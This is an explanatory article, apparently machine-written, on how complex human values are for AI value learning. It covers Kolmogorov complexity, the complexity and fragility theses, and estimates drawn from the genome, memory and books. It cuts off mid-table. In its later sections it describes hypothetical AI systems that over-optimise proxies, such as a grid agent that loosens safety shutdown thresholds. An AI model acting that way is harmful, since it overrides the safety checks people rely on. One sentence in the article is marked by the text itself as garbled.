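# The complexity of human values in value learning, and whether biases count

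## What does it mean to say that human values are complex?

Value learning means building an AI system that infers what people value from evidence, such as their choices and statements, instead of having programmers specify those values by hand. The evidence is messy because people make mistakes, some of them systematic. Anyone who designs such a system has to take a position, openly or not, on how much information human values contain and whether people's systematic mistakes are part of those values.

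Suppose a customer draws a raffle ticket numbered 88, and a shopkeeper then asks for the most she would pay for a box of chocolates. She offers $20. If the number had been 12, she would have offered $9. This effect, which psychologists call anchoring, shifts people's estimates towards a number they have just seen. A learning system that observes her could record that she values chocolate more after seeing high numbers, or that the box is worth a steady amount to her, perhaps $14, and stray numbers distort her offers. Her offers fit both records equally well, though most people would choose the second.

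### Wants, errors and behaviour

A policy is the rule by which an agent picks an action in every situation. The customer's policy includes what she would offer after every possible ticket, not only the offers she makes. A reward function scores states or actions, and here it formally represents what she wants. The planner maps a reward function to a policy, and it includes all of her rationality, errors and limits. If R is the reward function, p the planner and π the policy, then p(R) = π. Any pair of p and R that reproduces the observed policy is a decomposition of it.

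Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function R from observed behaviour, which requires an assumption about the planner. If the designer assumes that the customer is perfectly rational, R has to include the ticket number, because a rational customer offers more only when the box is worth more to her. If the designer instead assumes a planner that pulls every offer towards the last number seen, R can leave the ticket number out.

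A bias is a systematic, non-random departure of choices from what would best serve the person's preferences. A shopper who occasionally misreads a price tag is only noisy. The customer with the ticket shows a bias if she does not care about the ticket for its own sake. That condition is awkward because the definition of a bias refers to preferences, which are what the learner is trying to find. Her apparent taste for chocolate after high numbers is a pseudo-preference, a pattern in choices that looks like a preference but that the person would not endorse, or that shifts with irrelevant features of the situation. Calling the ticket irrelevant requires a normative assumption, which is an assumption, not supplied by observing behaviour, about what counts as a preference or an error.

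### Kolmogorov complexity

"Complex" has a technical meaning in this debate. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. In the notation of *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025),

K(x) = min{ |p| : U(p) = x },

where p is now a program, |p| is its length, and U is a fixed universal machine, in effect a programming language. A string of alternating 0s and 1s can be very long and still simple. As *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) explains, "n repetitions of 01" describes the whole string, and this description grows only by about log₂(n). A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has no such shortcut, and the shortest program for it has to contain more or less the whole record. The measure also applies to computable functions, as *Thermodynamic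 costs of Turing Machines* (2019) sets out, so a computable reward function has a Kolmogorov complexity too.

The complexity figure depends on the programming language. Kolmogorov's invariance theorem of 1965, which *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) proves in full, limits this dependence. For any two universal languages, there is a constant c such that the two complexities of any object differ by at most c, because a program in one language can include an interpreter for the other. But the theorem doesn't limit how large c can be. The constant becomes negligible as strings get longer, whereas for one particular object, such as a person's values, it could dominate the figure. An engineer could even design a language in which one symbol means "human values". The complexity would then be tiny, because the language itself would contain all of the information.

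Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable. Any program that prints an object gives an upper bound on the object's complexity, and a shorter program gives a tighter one. To prove that no shorter program exists, one would have to know what all the shorter programs do, and there is no general method for detecting which of them run forever. So a ten-megabyte program that captured someone's values would show that their complexity is at most ten megabytes, give or take an amount that depends on the programming language. Years of failing to write a small program might reasonably make people doubt that one exists, but would not prove that none does.

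Conditional complexity, K(x | y), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when the machine already has y. Let y be the record of a million coin flips and x the same record in reverse order. On its own, x takes about a million bits to describe, but given y, a one-line program that reverses its input is enough. Values may be a little like x, in that they take many bits to describe from nothing but far fewer to describe to a system that already has a library of human writing.

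### The complexity thesis

Since the 2000s, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has defended the claim that human values are complex. MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) states that "it takes a large chunk of Kolmogorov complexity to describe even idealized human preferences." Because the preferences are idealized, the claim is about what people would want in reflective equilibrium, rather than how untidy their everyday behaviour is. Reflective equilibrium is the state a person reaches after adjusting her principles and her particular judgements until they agree.

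Yudkowsky's *Complexity of value* starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people seem to value for their own sake, including life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and novelty. Yudkowsky argues that the list can't be reduced to happiness, even though freedom, for example, tends to make people happier. An agent that valued only happiness might grant people freedom if it had little power, but a very powerful one could produce more happiness by making a large number of brains set to maximum happiness, and would then have no reason to preserve freedom. He contrasts values with factual reasoning, which has a simple core (prefer simple hypotheses, and prefer those that fit the evidence) that works both for finding fruit and for working out the motion of planets. If values have no such core, an agent's good conduct on a few kinds of moral problem gives little assurance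 that it will act well on the next kind.

In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky argues that evolution gave humans many separate desires even though natural selection favours only one thing, the spread of genes. No early brain could represent that aim, let alone foresee that eating fat in autumn would help its owner to breed in spring. But evolution could produce brains that found particular things rewarding, such as sugar, sex, allies and new discoveries. When humans later became able to plan, they planned for those rewards and not for the spread of genes, which is why they invented contraception.

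Yudkowsky also offers a counting argument. Most strings of 1,000 bytes do not compress, and he puts the share that shrink to 990 bytes at below 1 in 1,024. The true share is far smaller, below one in 10²³, because saving ten bytes means saving 80 bits, and there are too few programs that short. But this count only shows that a string drawn at random is unlikely to compress. Human values are not drawn at random, and many things with a history have a short description. Yudkowsky grants that no single demonstration rules out every proposed simple principle. The argument supports a starting presumption against such principles, which should probably be dropped if someone found a good one.

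Evolution explains why people have many drives, but the complexity thesis is about the values they would keep after reflection. A person who thinks hard about boredom, for example, might decide that it is a nuisance and not something she values. If people discarded enough such drives on reflection, their remaining values could be fairly simple. But some desires seem likely to survive reflection, since someone who loves her children does not want to reason her way out of loving them. Even the theories of value that look simplest require many further decisions. A utilitarian who wants to maximise pleasure has to say which physical processes count as pleasure, whether two identical copies of a mind count twice, and how to compare infinite worlds. These replies make the thesis plausible only to readers who share the intuitions behind them, and people may well reach different conclusions on reflection.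 How complex human values are therefore depends partly on which drives count as values.

[Correction to the paragraph above: the sentence that begins "These replies make the thesis plausible" came out garbled. It should read: "These replies make the thesis plausible without proving it, and people may well reflect their way to different places."]

Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, which complicates the definition. Yudkowsky imagines a tiny program that re-runs whole evolutionary histories, creating and discarding a hundred billion intelligent species until one resembles humanity. Such a program might pick out human values in very few bits, but running it would involve an absurd amount of computing power and suffering. He therefore counts the thesis as true if no workable and acceptable method of AI development offers a short, reliably knowable specification of an AI's goals that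 achieves enough of the possible value. He also exempts "meta" solutions, such as a system that detects ambiguities in its labelled data and asks about them, an example given in the discussion under Arbital's *Complexity of value*, a copy of the same article. Value learning is itself a "meta" solution, so the thesis is an argument for it.

### The fragility thesis

The fragility of human values is a separate claim from their complexity, and concerns what happens when a specification of them is slightly wrong. MIRI writes that "getting a goal system 90% right does not give you 90% of the value", just as dialing nine of a phone number's ten digits correctly does not connect you to someone who is 90% similar to your friend.

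The phone number also shows why one of the two theses can hold without the other. It is fragile but simple, since ten digits hold only about 33 bits. A long address book is complex, but it is robust because losing one entry means losing only one contact.

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues mainly from three imagined minds, each with nearly all of human value. One lacks boredom and replays a single excellent experience until the end of time. Another enjoys the feeling of discovery and love without caring whether it has discovered anything or loves anyone real. The last makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience, though Yudkowsky is unsure that such a mind is possible. He claims that more than one such omission would be enough on its own to make the future worthless, but not that every omission would.

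How much is lost by leaving out one part of value depends on how the parts combine. If total value is a sum, a + b + c, setting a to zero loses only a's share, but if it is a product, a × b × c, everything is lost. The thought experiments suggest that some parts multiply, and consciousness is the most convincing case. However, these experiments rely on judgement rather than measurement, and each describes a mind with control over the whole future. They provide much less evidence about a small error in a system with modest powers.

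For AI, the complexity thesis implies that programmers cannot write adequate values by hand and that a goal chosen at random will almost certainly not match human values. The fragility thesis implies that a poorly constructed system might produce a world with almost nothing of worth, even without a hostile aim, as the LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* says. Neither thesis implies that a capable system would fail to understand people. Yudkowsky added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* in May 2024 stressing that his point is about how much an AI's goals must contain, not what the AI can predict.

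### Four quantities that people confuse

The description length of values is their Kolmogorov complexity. Their dimension is the number of separate quantities needed to score outcomes, and the two can differ widely. A reward function might depend on a single quantity, such as how funny a joke is, but need an enormous program to compute it. Another might add up a million quantities with equal weights, all generated by a short loop. Frankena's list gives a rough idea of the dimension of human values but little idea of their description length, because each word on it may need a long definition.

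The number of examples needed to learn values depends on which specifications the learner initially considers possible. A learner that treats every 1,000-byte specification as possible needs at least 8,000 yes-or-no answers in the worst case, one for each bit. If only two candidates remain, one question that distinguishes them is enough, however long each candidate is. More data does not help if the examples never vary in the relevant way, and Yudkowsky worries about labelled data that leave 50 of the 1,000 bytes undetermined for this reason. For example, if every happy being in the data is also conscious, the learner cannot tell from any amount of such data whether consciousness matters.

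Complex values need not favour complex outcomes. A person could have every ordinary human value and also an overwhelming wish to cover planets with identical marble spheres. She would live much like her neighbours because she could not act on that wish, but a powerful AI system with exactly her values would fill the universe with spheres. Ordinary people may resemble her slightly. Limited resources can satisfy most of their desires, such as the desire for chocolate, but a few desires might keep growing with the resources available. Those few would then shape most of a very rich future, and a system that held only them might lose little, provided that overall value is the sum of the separate values and not their product. Simple values can also favour complex outcomes. The goal of producing patterns that compress badly takes one line to state, but its outcomes are as complex as possible.

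### Why every learner assumes a size

A designer cannot stay neutral about all this and let the data decide, because a learner needs a set of candidate reward functions before it can compare any of them with behaviour. A common choice in IRL is a weighted sum of features, R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s), where each φ measures something about the state s and each w is a weight to learn. With 20 features and 8 bits for each weight, the learner can distinguish at most 2¹⁶⁰ reward functions, so it can learn at most 160 bits about a person's values beyond what the designer put into the features. A neural network can learn far more, but its finite set of parameters still limits how much.

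Bayesian learners start from a prior, a probability for each candidate before any data arrive. *Quantum Kolmogorov Complexity Based on Classical Descriptions* presents the best-known example, m(x) = 2^(−K(x)), as a rigorous form of Occam's razor. Each extra bit of complexity halves the starting probability, so a candidate ten bits longer begins 1,024 times less likely. A designer cannot give infinitely many candidates equal probability, because the probabilities must sum to one. Any prior over descriptions of unlimited length must therefore eventually give longer ones less and less probability, and the designer can choose only how fast it falls. A preference for short accounts of behaviour does not by itself distinguish wants from mistakes.

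In the chocolate shop, this choice includes whether to count the raffle ticket as a feature. If the features describe only the box, the learner has to treat the gap between $20 and $9 as noise or error. Adding the ticket lets the learner represent the gap as a taste in the customer's reward function.

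## Can the complexity of human values be estimated before they are learned?

Nobody has measured the complexity of human values, but several people have tried to make rough estimates from things that are easier to count, such as the DNA that builds a person, how much people remember, and the books that explain how to care for people. Their figures range from about 6 kilobytes to thousands of terabytes. Much of that spread comes from measuring different things, and most of the figures are guesses rather than upper bounds.

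### The genome

Human DNA is a sequence of about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four types and takes 2 bits to record, so the sequence holds 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. *Kolomogorov complexity of human values*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses this figure to build an upper bound on the complexity of human values. Given the genome, some basic biochemistry and a few facts about the Earth, a powerful enough computer could simulate whole human societies and study them until it worked out what people value. The simulated people would have to eat, so the post adds the genomes of enough crops to support farming, for a total of roughly 10 gigabytes. Smith (2006), in *Information content of human intelligence and life*, lists wheat at 30 billion bits, more than four times the human figure.

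DNA does nothing without a cell to read it, so one could object that the egg and the womb belong in the count. In effect, the cell is the programming language, and the choice of language can add an unknown constant. The constant is presumably modest, because the laws of chemistry are compact and DNA itself specifies most of the cell's machinery. Growth also adds little design. For example, one innate connection in the brain makes an underfed body burn less energy on keeping warm. Nothing in chemistry favours that connection over the many useless ones that could have formed, so some stretch of DNA must specify it. The genome has room for only a limited number of such connections.

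A person carries two copies of almost all of this sequence, one from each parent. The science writer Dynomight, in *How Much Information is in DNA?* (2025), estimates that the pair takes up about 1.5 gigabytes. The copies are nearly identical, and the best methods compress a single copy by about 25%, so Dynomight estimates that the pair would shrink to 4.6 billion bits, or 575 megabytes. Programs that already hold a reference genome can store a person's DNA in under 120 million bits, or 15 megabytes. This smaller figure is a conditional complexity, which covers only how one person differs from the reference. It leaves out whatever DNA makes nearly everyone care about food, friends and children, because the reference already contains it.

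Much of the genome may do nothing. Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014), in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, aligned the genomes of pairs of mammals and measured the distances between insertions and deletions. These mutations accumulate at random in DNA that has no function, so the lengths of the undisturbed stretches between them can be predicted. The researchers found many more long stretches than chance would produce, presumably because mutations there harmed the animals that carried them. They estimated that selection currently preserves 8.2% of the human genome (range 7.1% to 9.2%), or about 64 megabytes at 2 bits per base pair. Ponting (2023), in *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens*, reports that the Zoonomia project later compared 240 mammals and arrived at a share of at least 11.6%, which comes to 83 megabytes. If any DNA that shows biochemical activity counts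 as functional, the share rises to about 80%, or 620 megabytes.

The smaller figures are less secure as upper bounds. The whole genome can certainly build a person, but nobody has removed the other nine-tenths and grown a person from what was left. Rands and colleagues also accept that recent selection can give some DNA a function that long-term patterns don't reveal. Dynomight proposes a more direct measure, the shortest compressed DNA that would still grow into someone who looks and behaves the same, and guesses that 75% to 98% of the sequence could be cut, though "nobody knows". That leaves 2% to 25% of 12 billion bits, or 30 to 375 megabytes. Dynomight's essay gives 60 to 750 megabytes because of an error that counts the 2 bits per base pair twice.

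Smith gets a far lower figure by looking at a later stage of development. DNA shapes the body through a network of interacting proteins and other chemicals, and someone with the equations for that network could in principle predict how the brain grows without the DNA. He estimates that the network holds either 2.4 or 32 million bits, depending on how many kinds of RNA molecule matter to it. By his own rough estimate, 2% of this accounts for human intelligence, which gives 6 or 81 kilobytes. That share covers only what makes humans intelligent when other animals are not, so it would mostly leave out a parent's attachment to her baby, which humans share with many other mammals.

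### What the genome figure leaves out

Unpacking DNA by simulation would take an enormous amount of computing. The forum author accepts that it might be beyond even an AI system far more capable than people. The bound still holds, because Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, but a learner can't use a description that it can't unpack.

A simulation would also produce people, with everything that people do, and someone would still have to extract their values. Simulated customers in a simulated chocolate shop would offer more money after drawing high-numbered tickets. In symbols,

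K(values) ≤ K(people) + K(values | people) + c,

where c is a small constant. The genome limits only K(people), and even that only if the people need no particular history. K(values | people) is the length of a rule that takes a complete account of people and returns what they value. The forum author expects enough research on the simulated people to settle the matter, but the researchers would first have to say what they were looking for. The rule might be as short as "whatever they would agree on after long reflection". It might also turn out that this phrase needs a long program to make it precise.

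Another objection is that DNA may contain only a generator of values, not the values themselves. The generator takes in years of experience and produces what an adult cares about. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shows how much a generator and its output can differ in size. Its reward fits on one line: +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. After training, it has a value function, which scores any position by how promising it looks and contains millions of bits. Reversing the sign of the reward would have produced a completely different value function, even though the reward contains almost none of that function's detail.

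The comparison with people is imperfect, however, because AlphaZero learned only from games against itself. Its value function follows from the training program, the rules of chess and some random numbers. If a short seed generated those numbers, the function's Kolmogorov complexity is small, and the millions of bits are the size of the form in which the program can use it quickly. People also learn from the world around them. If G is the generator and D is everything a person experiences, her values are G(D), and

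K(G(D)) ≤ K(G) + K(D) + c.

The genome limits K(G) but not K(D). *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an estimate by Zheng and Meister that the senses take in about 10⁹ bits per second. At that rate, they take in as much data as the human genome can hold in about six seconds. Most of this data doesn't affect what a person wants, but a religious upbringing, a war or a long friendship can, and DNA contains no record of them. The forum author concedes this by applying the genome bound only to values apart from history and social context.

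### Whether DNA can refer to learned ideas

How much of an adult's values comes from the generator depends partly on how brains work. The alignment researcher Alex Turner argues in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that DNA can directly specify very little of the detail. His first example is a team that wants to build an AI system that values trees. The system will learn a concept of a tree during training, but nobody knows beforehand which parts of the network will hold that concept, or in what form. The team therefore can't write code in advance to count the trees that the network represents as real.

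Turner thinks the same obstacle applies to DNA and the human brain. People's concepts are probably in the cortex, which probably starts out more or less random, so the idea of death has no predictable location. Even the broad region that handles language varies from person to person. He therefore argues that DNA can't directly specify a circuit that fires only when someone thinks about death. He says the same of circuits that would detect a sunk cost, a scam, a chance to cheat on a partner, a person of higher status or a thought about one's family.

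Signals from the senses are different, because the nerve cells that lead from the eye are in predictable places, so DNA could wire a detector for cute faces and connect it to the brain's reward system. Turner concludes that the innate machinery is fairly simple and consists of the overall design of the brain's learning systems, a set of basic rewards, and some settings for how each region learns. Everything more specific has to come from that machinery's interaction with the world.

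His list mixes what most people would call values, such as caring about family, with what they would call errors, such as the sunk cost fallacy (continuing a bad project because of the money or effort already spent on it). If he is right, the same learning process produces both, and no stretch of DNA holds the values without the biases. An estimate based on the genome would then cover the values and biases together and couldn't be divided between them.

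People who are blind from birth care about others, even though their brains develop a very different layout. A circuit that relied on the usual location of the concept of a person would miss it in their brains. Turner uses this to answer the objection that concepts end up in predictable places, since people tend to learn edges first, then shapes, then persons, each in a typical part of the brain. The example is good evidence that caring doesn't require such a circuit. It is weaker evidence that sighted people lack one, because several mechanisms could produce the same concern. Turner grants that evolution might have found some other method. He first gave a 4% chance that DNA has access to several interesting mental events, raised it to 8% after talking with the researcher Richard Ngo, and cut it to 3% after reading about a 1950s dispute over instinct. In that dispute, Daniel Lehrman argued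 that chicks do not peck purely by instinct, because the movement develops out of earlier movements inside the egg.

A reviewer in the comments under Turner's post objects that he overlooks the order in which brains evolved. Old circuits, such as those for fear and hunger, existed long before the cortex and send it signals about the state of the body. Because the cortex learns partly by predicting those signals, its concepts become tied to the old circuits. For example, the fear circuits respond when someone thinks about a dangerous-looking man with a weapon. On this view, DNA has access to many of the ideas that mattered in evolution. Turner asked whether anyone knows this, since his post disputes it. The thread includes a further request for evidence that this access extends to abstract concepts, but no such evidence.

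Even so, the two accounts overlap more than the exchange suggests. The critic's mechanism also requires learning to connect a concept with an innate response, and Turner allows that DNA shapes the adult brain indirectly. They disagree about how specific the innate responses are, and therefore about how large the generator is. People quickly learn to fear snakes and spiders when they see others afraid of them, but both animals have distinctive shapes that an innate visual circuit could detect, so the example fits either account. Even if the critic is right, the generator has to fit in the genome.

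### How much people remember

If people learn most of their values, the amount they learn is worth estimating. Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, estimated that an adult's long-term memory holds around 10⁹ bits of information. According to *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988), Landauer used experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to music, and then took tests minutes or days later. Many of the experiments compared their scores with those of people who had never seen the material, which removes the effect of lucky guesses. Landauer divided the amount remembered by the time spent studying and got close to 2 bits per second for every kind of material.

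*How Complex Are Individual Differences?* reproduces Landauer's table, with rates of 1.2 bits per second for reading and 2.3 for pictures. Seventy years of sixteen-hour days contain about 1.5 billion seconds, so these rates give 1.8 and 3.4 billion bits if nothing is forgotten. Landauer's central estimate, which accounts for forgetting, is 1.4 billion bits, or 175 megabytes. His separate estimate, based on the number of words people know, is 0.5 billion bits.

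Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, made a similar estimate for English. They estimated how uncertain a learner is before and after acquiring the language, and took the difference as the information learned. Their best guess is 12.5 million bits, within a range from 0.8 to 40.8 million. Grammar accounts for only about 700 bits. Nearly all the rest comes from the meanings of words, which they put at 12 million bits by assuming 40,000 words, 300 dimensions of meaning per word and 1 bit per dimension.

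Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate of 300 bits for a word such as "friendship" makes a list of human values look very simple, but those bits only locate the word within a space of possible meanings. The estimate leaves out the information needed to build that space. Knowing roughly what people mean by friendship also takes much less information than knowing how a particular person would weigh a friend's secret against a stranger's safety.

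Adding Landauer's 175 megabytes to the genome's 775 doesn't give a ceiling on the complexity of one person's values, culture included, because his tests didn't detect everything that people retain from experience. They didn't cover skills such as riding a bicycle, as Merkle points out, and people probably acquire some of their values in a similar way. For example, a man bitten by a dog at the age of two may dislike dogs all his life without remembering the bite.

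A safer upper limit is the amount of data needed to describe a whole brain. A 2008 report by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom on the prospects for copying brains into computers allows 8 bytes for each of 10¹⁵ connections between neurons, or 8,000 terabytes, according to *How Complex Are Individual Differences?* This is over 40 million times Landauer's figure. It should cover everything one adult values, provided that neurons and their connections are enough detail, though nearly all of it presumably has nothing to do with values.

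Behaviour carries less information than either the senses or the brain. Zheng and Meister estimate the rate at about 10 bits per second, although other researchers contest the figure, as *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* notes. That comes to roughly 1.9 gigabytes over the same 1.5 billion seconds. If the rate is right, a system that watched everything one person did in 70 years could learn at most that much about her values from her behaviour alone. Her values could contain more information than this, because many situations that would reveal them never arise.

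### Books about looking after people

*Kolomogorov complexity of human values* also raises the question of how long a description of human values would have to be for a realistic AI system to use it. This is the amount a capable system would have to read about people before they could reasonably trust it to, say, cure cancer without doing something terrible along the way.

He bases his low estimate on zookeepers, who keep animals alive without simulating their cells. He would trust a capable system to look after one species if it had read ten books of a thousand pages each on zookeeping and ten more on veterinary medicine. That is about 10⁸ bytes, or 10⁹ if the books are well illustrated. He gets a similar figure for parenting. A handful of good books on raising children, about 10 megabytes with some pictures, can noticeably improve someone's parenting, so he supposes the whole skill takes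 about ten times as much. His high estimate allows for a hundred large books on each of a hundred subjects, including medicine, sociology and ecology. Those ten thousand books come to about 10¹¹ bytes, or 10¹² with plenty of illustrations. His range for human values is therefore 10⁸ to 10¹² bytes, which would fit on a USB stick.

These figures are easier to connect with a real engineering project than the genome is, but the books are an odd stand-in for values. Most of a medical textbook explains how to treat diseases, while people's preference not to have them can be stated in one sentence, so the estimate is probably too high in this respect. It may be too low in others, because books leave out what their readers already know. For example, parenting manuals don't mention that a child shouldn't be kept in a cupboard. The author partly deals with this by giving the system a language model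 that can predict how people would react to a given treatment, but he doesn't count the model's own complexity. His figure is therefore a conditional complexity, and a commenter suggests that values could be described far more briefly to a system that already had a snapshot of the internet.

The estimate also depends on the standard of success. Zoos have trouble breeding some species, such as pandas, and a healthy animal can still have a poor life. The author admits that a future in which AI systems kept people as zoos keep animals would not be great. He would accept it as a start, because people can complain in much more detail than pandas can, and a system with the goal of improving could use those complaints. The 10⁸ bytes therefore cover only a tolerable start, and the rest of human values would be learned later through conversation.

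### Upper bounds, guesses and the missing lower bound

| Estimate | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of the human genome | 775 MB | Upper bound on what DNA contributes, given a cell to read it and unlimited computing |
| DNA that selection preserves | 64–83 MB | Estimate of the part of the genome that matters |
| Smith's protein network | 6 or 81 KB | Guess about what makes humans intelligent |
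| Landauer's memory estimates | 60–425 MB | Estimate of what people can recall or recognise |
| Mollica and Piantadosi's language estimate | 0.1–5 MB | Estimate for one subject that people learn |
| Neurons and their connections | 8,000 TB | Upper bound on one adult, if this level of detail is enough |
| Books on looking after people | 100 MB–1 TB | Guess about a well-informed reader |

Both upper bounds in the table apply to people, so a bound on values must also include the length of the rule that picks out a person's values. The estimates in between might be too high or too low. Several of them fall between tens and hundreds of megabytes, but this may well be a coincidence because they measure such different things.

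No row gives a lower bound, and better measurements would not supply one. In the 1970s the mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved that any sound system of axioms has a limit, L, such that the system can't prove that any particular object has complexity greater than L. If there were no such limit, then for any L a program could search through the system's proofs until it found one showing that some object needs more than L bits, and print that object. The program would need only a fixed amount of code plus the digits of L, which take about log₂(L) bits. For a large enough L, the program would be shorter than L bits, yet it would print an object that needs more than L bits, which is a contradiction. For ordinary mathematics and a reasonable programming language, the limit is probably below even Smith's 6 kilobytes.

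Mollica and Piantadosi report a lower bound for language, but it depends on what the learner is assumed to start with. For the meanings of words, they suppose that a child already has 40,000 concepts and has to match them to 40,000 words, with every matching equally likely at the start. Picking out the right matching takes log₂(40,000!) bits, or about 554,000. A child who began with better guesses would need fewer bits to learn the same English words. The same calculation for a value-learning system would also depend on the system's prior.

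## What goes wrong when a learner assumes too little or too much complexity?

Since nobody can measure the complexity of human values in advance, a designer may well allow for the wrong amount. A learner that allows for too little might underfit, settling on a rule such as "people want money" and ignoring everything else people care about. A learner that allows for too much overfits, treating every accident of behaviour as something people want. A set of working notes from 2022, *[Rough notes, BAIS] Human values and cyclical preferences*, gives the absurd example that people want to raise their left arm by 2 centimetres on 7 May 2022 if they are in some specific place.

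### Too little complexity

A system that assumes people want only money could still be useful while it has little power, because people do want money. It causes problems when it optimises hard, because making money takes time, attention and materials that people also need for everything else.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a mathematical model of a robot that optimises a proxy for a person's utility. The person wants more of every attribute of the world, but resources are limited, so the attributes compete. The proxy covers only some of them. If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy counts, so the state would not be final.

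Their example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of these four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and none can fall below 0, so total utility starts at 16. If the system shifts resources evenly from diversity and well-being to revenue and engagement, the designers would first see a real improvement, as the total rises to 20 when all four attributes equal 5. The total then falls to about 14 as diversity and well-being drop to zero.

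Utility in this example is a sum, so an omission can be harmful even when values don't multiply together. The loss stays small only because the example doesn't let any attribute fall below zero, whereas a real community can become much worse than indifferent. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the person can end up arbitrarily badly off if a missing attribute can fall far enough. This requires, roughly, that nothing achievable with the available resources can make up for an unlimited loss of any one attribute. But they assume that every attribute competes for the same resources, and a proxy that omits people's love of sunsets does little harm if making money doesn't make sunsets worse.

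Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how many bits about a designer's preferences a fixed goal must contain before a very capable agent can pursue it safely. They compare two kinds of ignorance. A robot with random controls falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward function would rearrange the world to suit it. They count a result as catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold between these two. Their lower bound has the form

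bits needed ≥ (1/a) × D(V ‖ ε),

where V is the threshold and ε is a small number, slightly above the value that comes from maximising an arbitrary goal. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probabilities are, and it grows as ε shrinks. It roughly tracks how many bits it takes to point to one safe outcome. The number a is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome, taken for the most attainable one. Most outcomes on any list will turn out to be unattainable, so the designer has to specify about 1/a safe ones.

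With V = 0.5, ε = 0.001 and a equal to one in a million, D is about 4 bits and the bound is 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is less than a phone photograph. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers in practice. For a coding agent, an outcome is a whole future record of requests, data and logs. Each outcome might take terabytes to specify, and the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes.

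These larger numbers depend on the assumption that nothing about the value of one outcome can be inferred from the value of another. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by sorting outcomes into groups with equal value, but the groups are still independent of each other. If 8,000 terabytes are enough to describe an adult's brain, a reward function that depends only on what is in the brain can't need millions of terabytes, so the values a human assigns to different outcomes must be related. The theorem therefore shows how bad underfitting could be if values hardly generalised, but it is not an estimate of how much information human values contain.

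They also prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, for any budget of information, some proxy does better than an uninformed policy if the agent optimises it weakly enough. How much complexity is too little therefore depends on how capable the system is. A weak agent managing a power grid might do some good by trying to reduce outages. A very capable one with the same goal might loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, which would reduce outages until a catastrophic blackout.

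### Too much complexity

Any policy looks perfectly rational under some reward function. One such function gives 1 point to the action the person would take in each situation and 0 to every other action. A system that maximises this reward does exactly what the person would do. In the chocolate shop, it would offer $20 after drawing ticket 88 and $9 after drawing ticket 12. It would copy the customer's policy without learning which of her choices served her well.

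A learned reward function that merely lists what the person does defeats much of the purpose of value learning. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) gives three cases in which researchers prefer a learned reward function to imitation: when the system must outperform people, when it must work in new environments, and when people need to interpret it. A reward function is also usually much shorter than a policy. A list of the person's actions has none of these advantages. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano likewise points to the difficulty of finding a policy better than the one the system is learning from.

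Overfitting can do more harm than imitation when the system applies what it has learned on a larger scale. People buy lottery tickets, drive without seatbelts and fall for advertisements. A learner that has to assume they are acting optimally must conclude that lottery tickets and driving without a seatbelt are valuable in themselves, and a powerful system might preserve both into the far future. If people do too little to prevent their own extinction, the learner must conclude that they don't much mind it. Some of these choices may be reasonable, since a lottery ticket can be a cheap way to spend an evening daydreaming, but the learner would reach the same conclusion about a buyer who misjudged the odds.

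Value learning also assumes an upper limit on complexity, because it makes sense only if a person's values are much simpler than the person who holds them. If describing her values took as much information as a whole brain emulation (a complete working copy of her brain in a computer), the emulation would predict her choices best, and learning her values separately would gain nothing. This limit is 8,000 terabytes, which is so far above the other estimates of complexity that it rules out very little. An emulation would also reproduce her mistakes, as the simulated people in the genome estimate would, so designers who had to rely on it would be imitating people again.

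### Counting the cost in bits

The minimum description length (MDL) principle is a standard way to balance underfitting against overfitting. It treats learning as compression. In the simplest version, which Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, explains, the best hypothesis H for some data D is the one that minimises

L(H) + L(D | H),

where L(H) is the length of the hypothesis in bits and L(D | H) is the length of the data given the hypothesis. A good hypothesis makes the second term short because only its errors need coding.

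Suppose a learner watches a shopper make 1,000 yes-or-no choices, and each rule about her behaviour takes 20 bits to state. If the rules predict all but m of the choices, the learner also has to record which m they miss. There are "1,000 choose m" possible sets of misses, so identifying the right one takes the base-2 logarithm of that number in bits. *Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code* likewise adds a model's code length to the logarithm of a number of combinations. For the shopper, the logarithm is approximately 1,000 × H(m/1,000), where H is the entropy function, H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q). This estimate is a few bits too high, and stating m would add about ten bits, but neither changes the ranking of the sets of rules.

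| Account of the 1,000 choices | Rules (bits) | Misses | Listing the misses (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rule | 20 | 200 | 722 | 742 |
| Ten rules | 200 | 50 | 286 | 486 |
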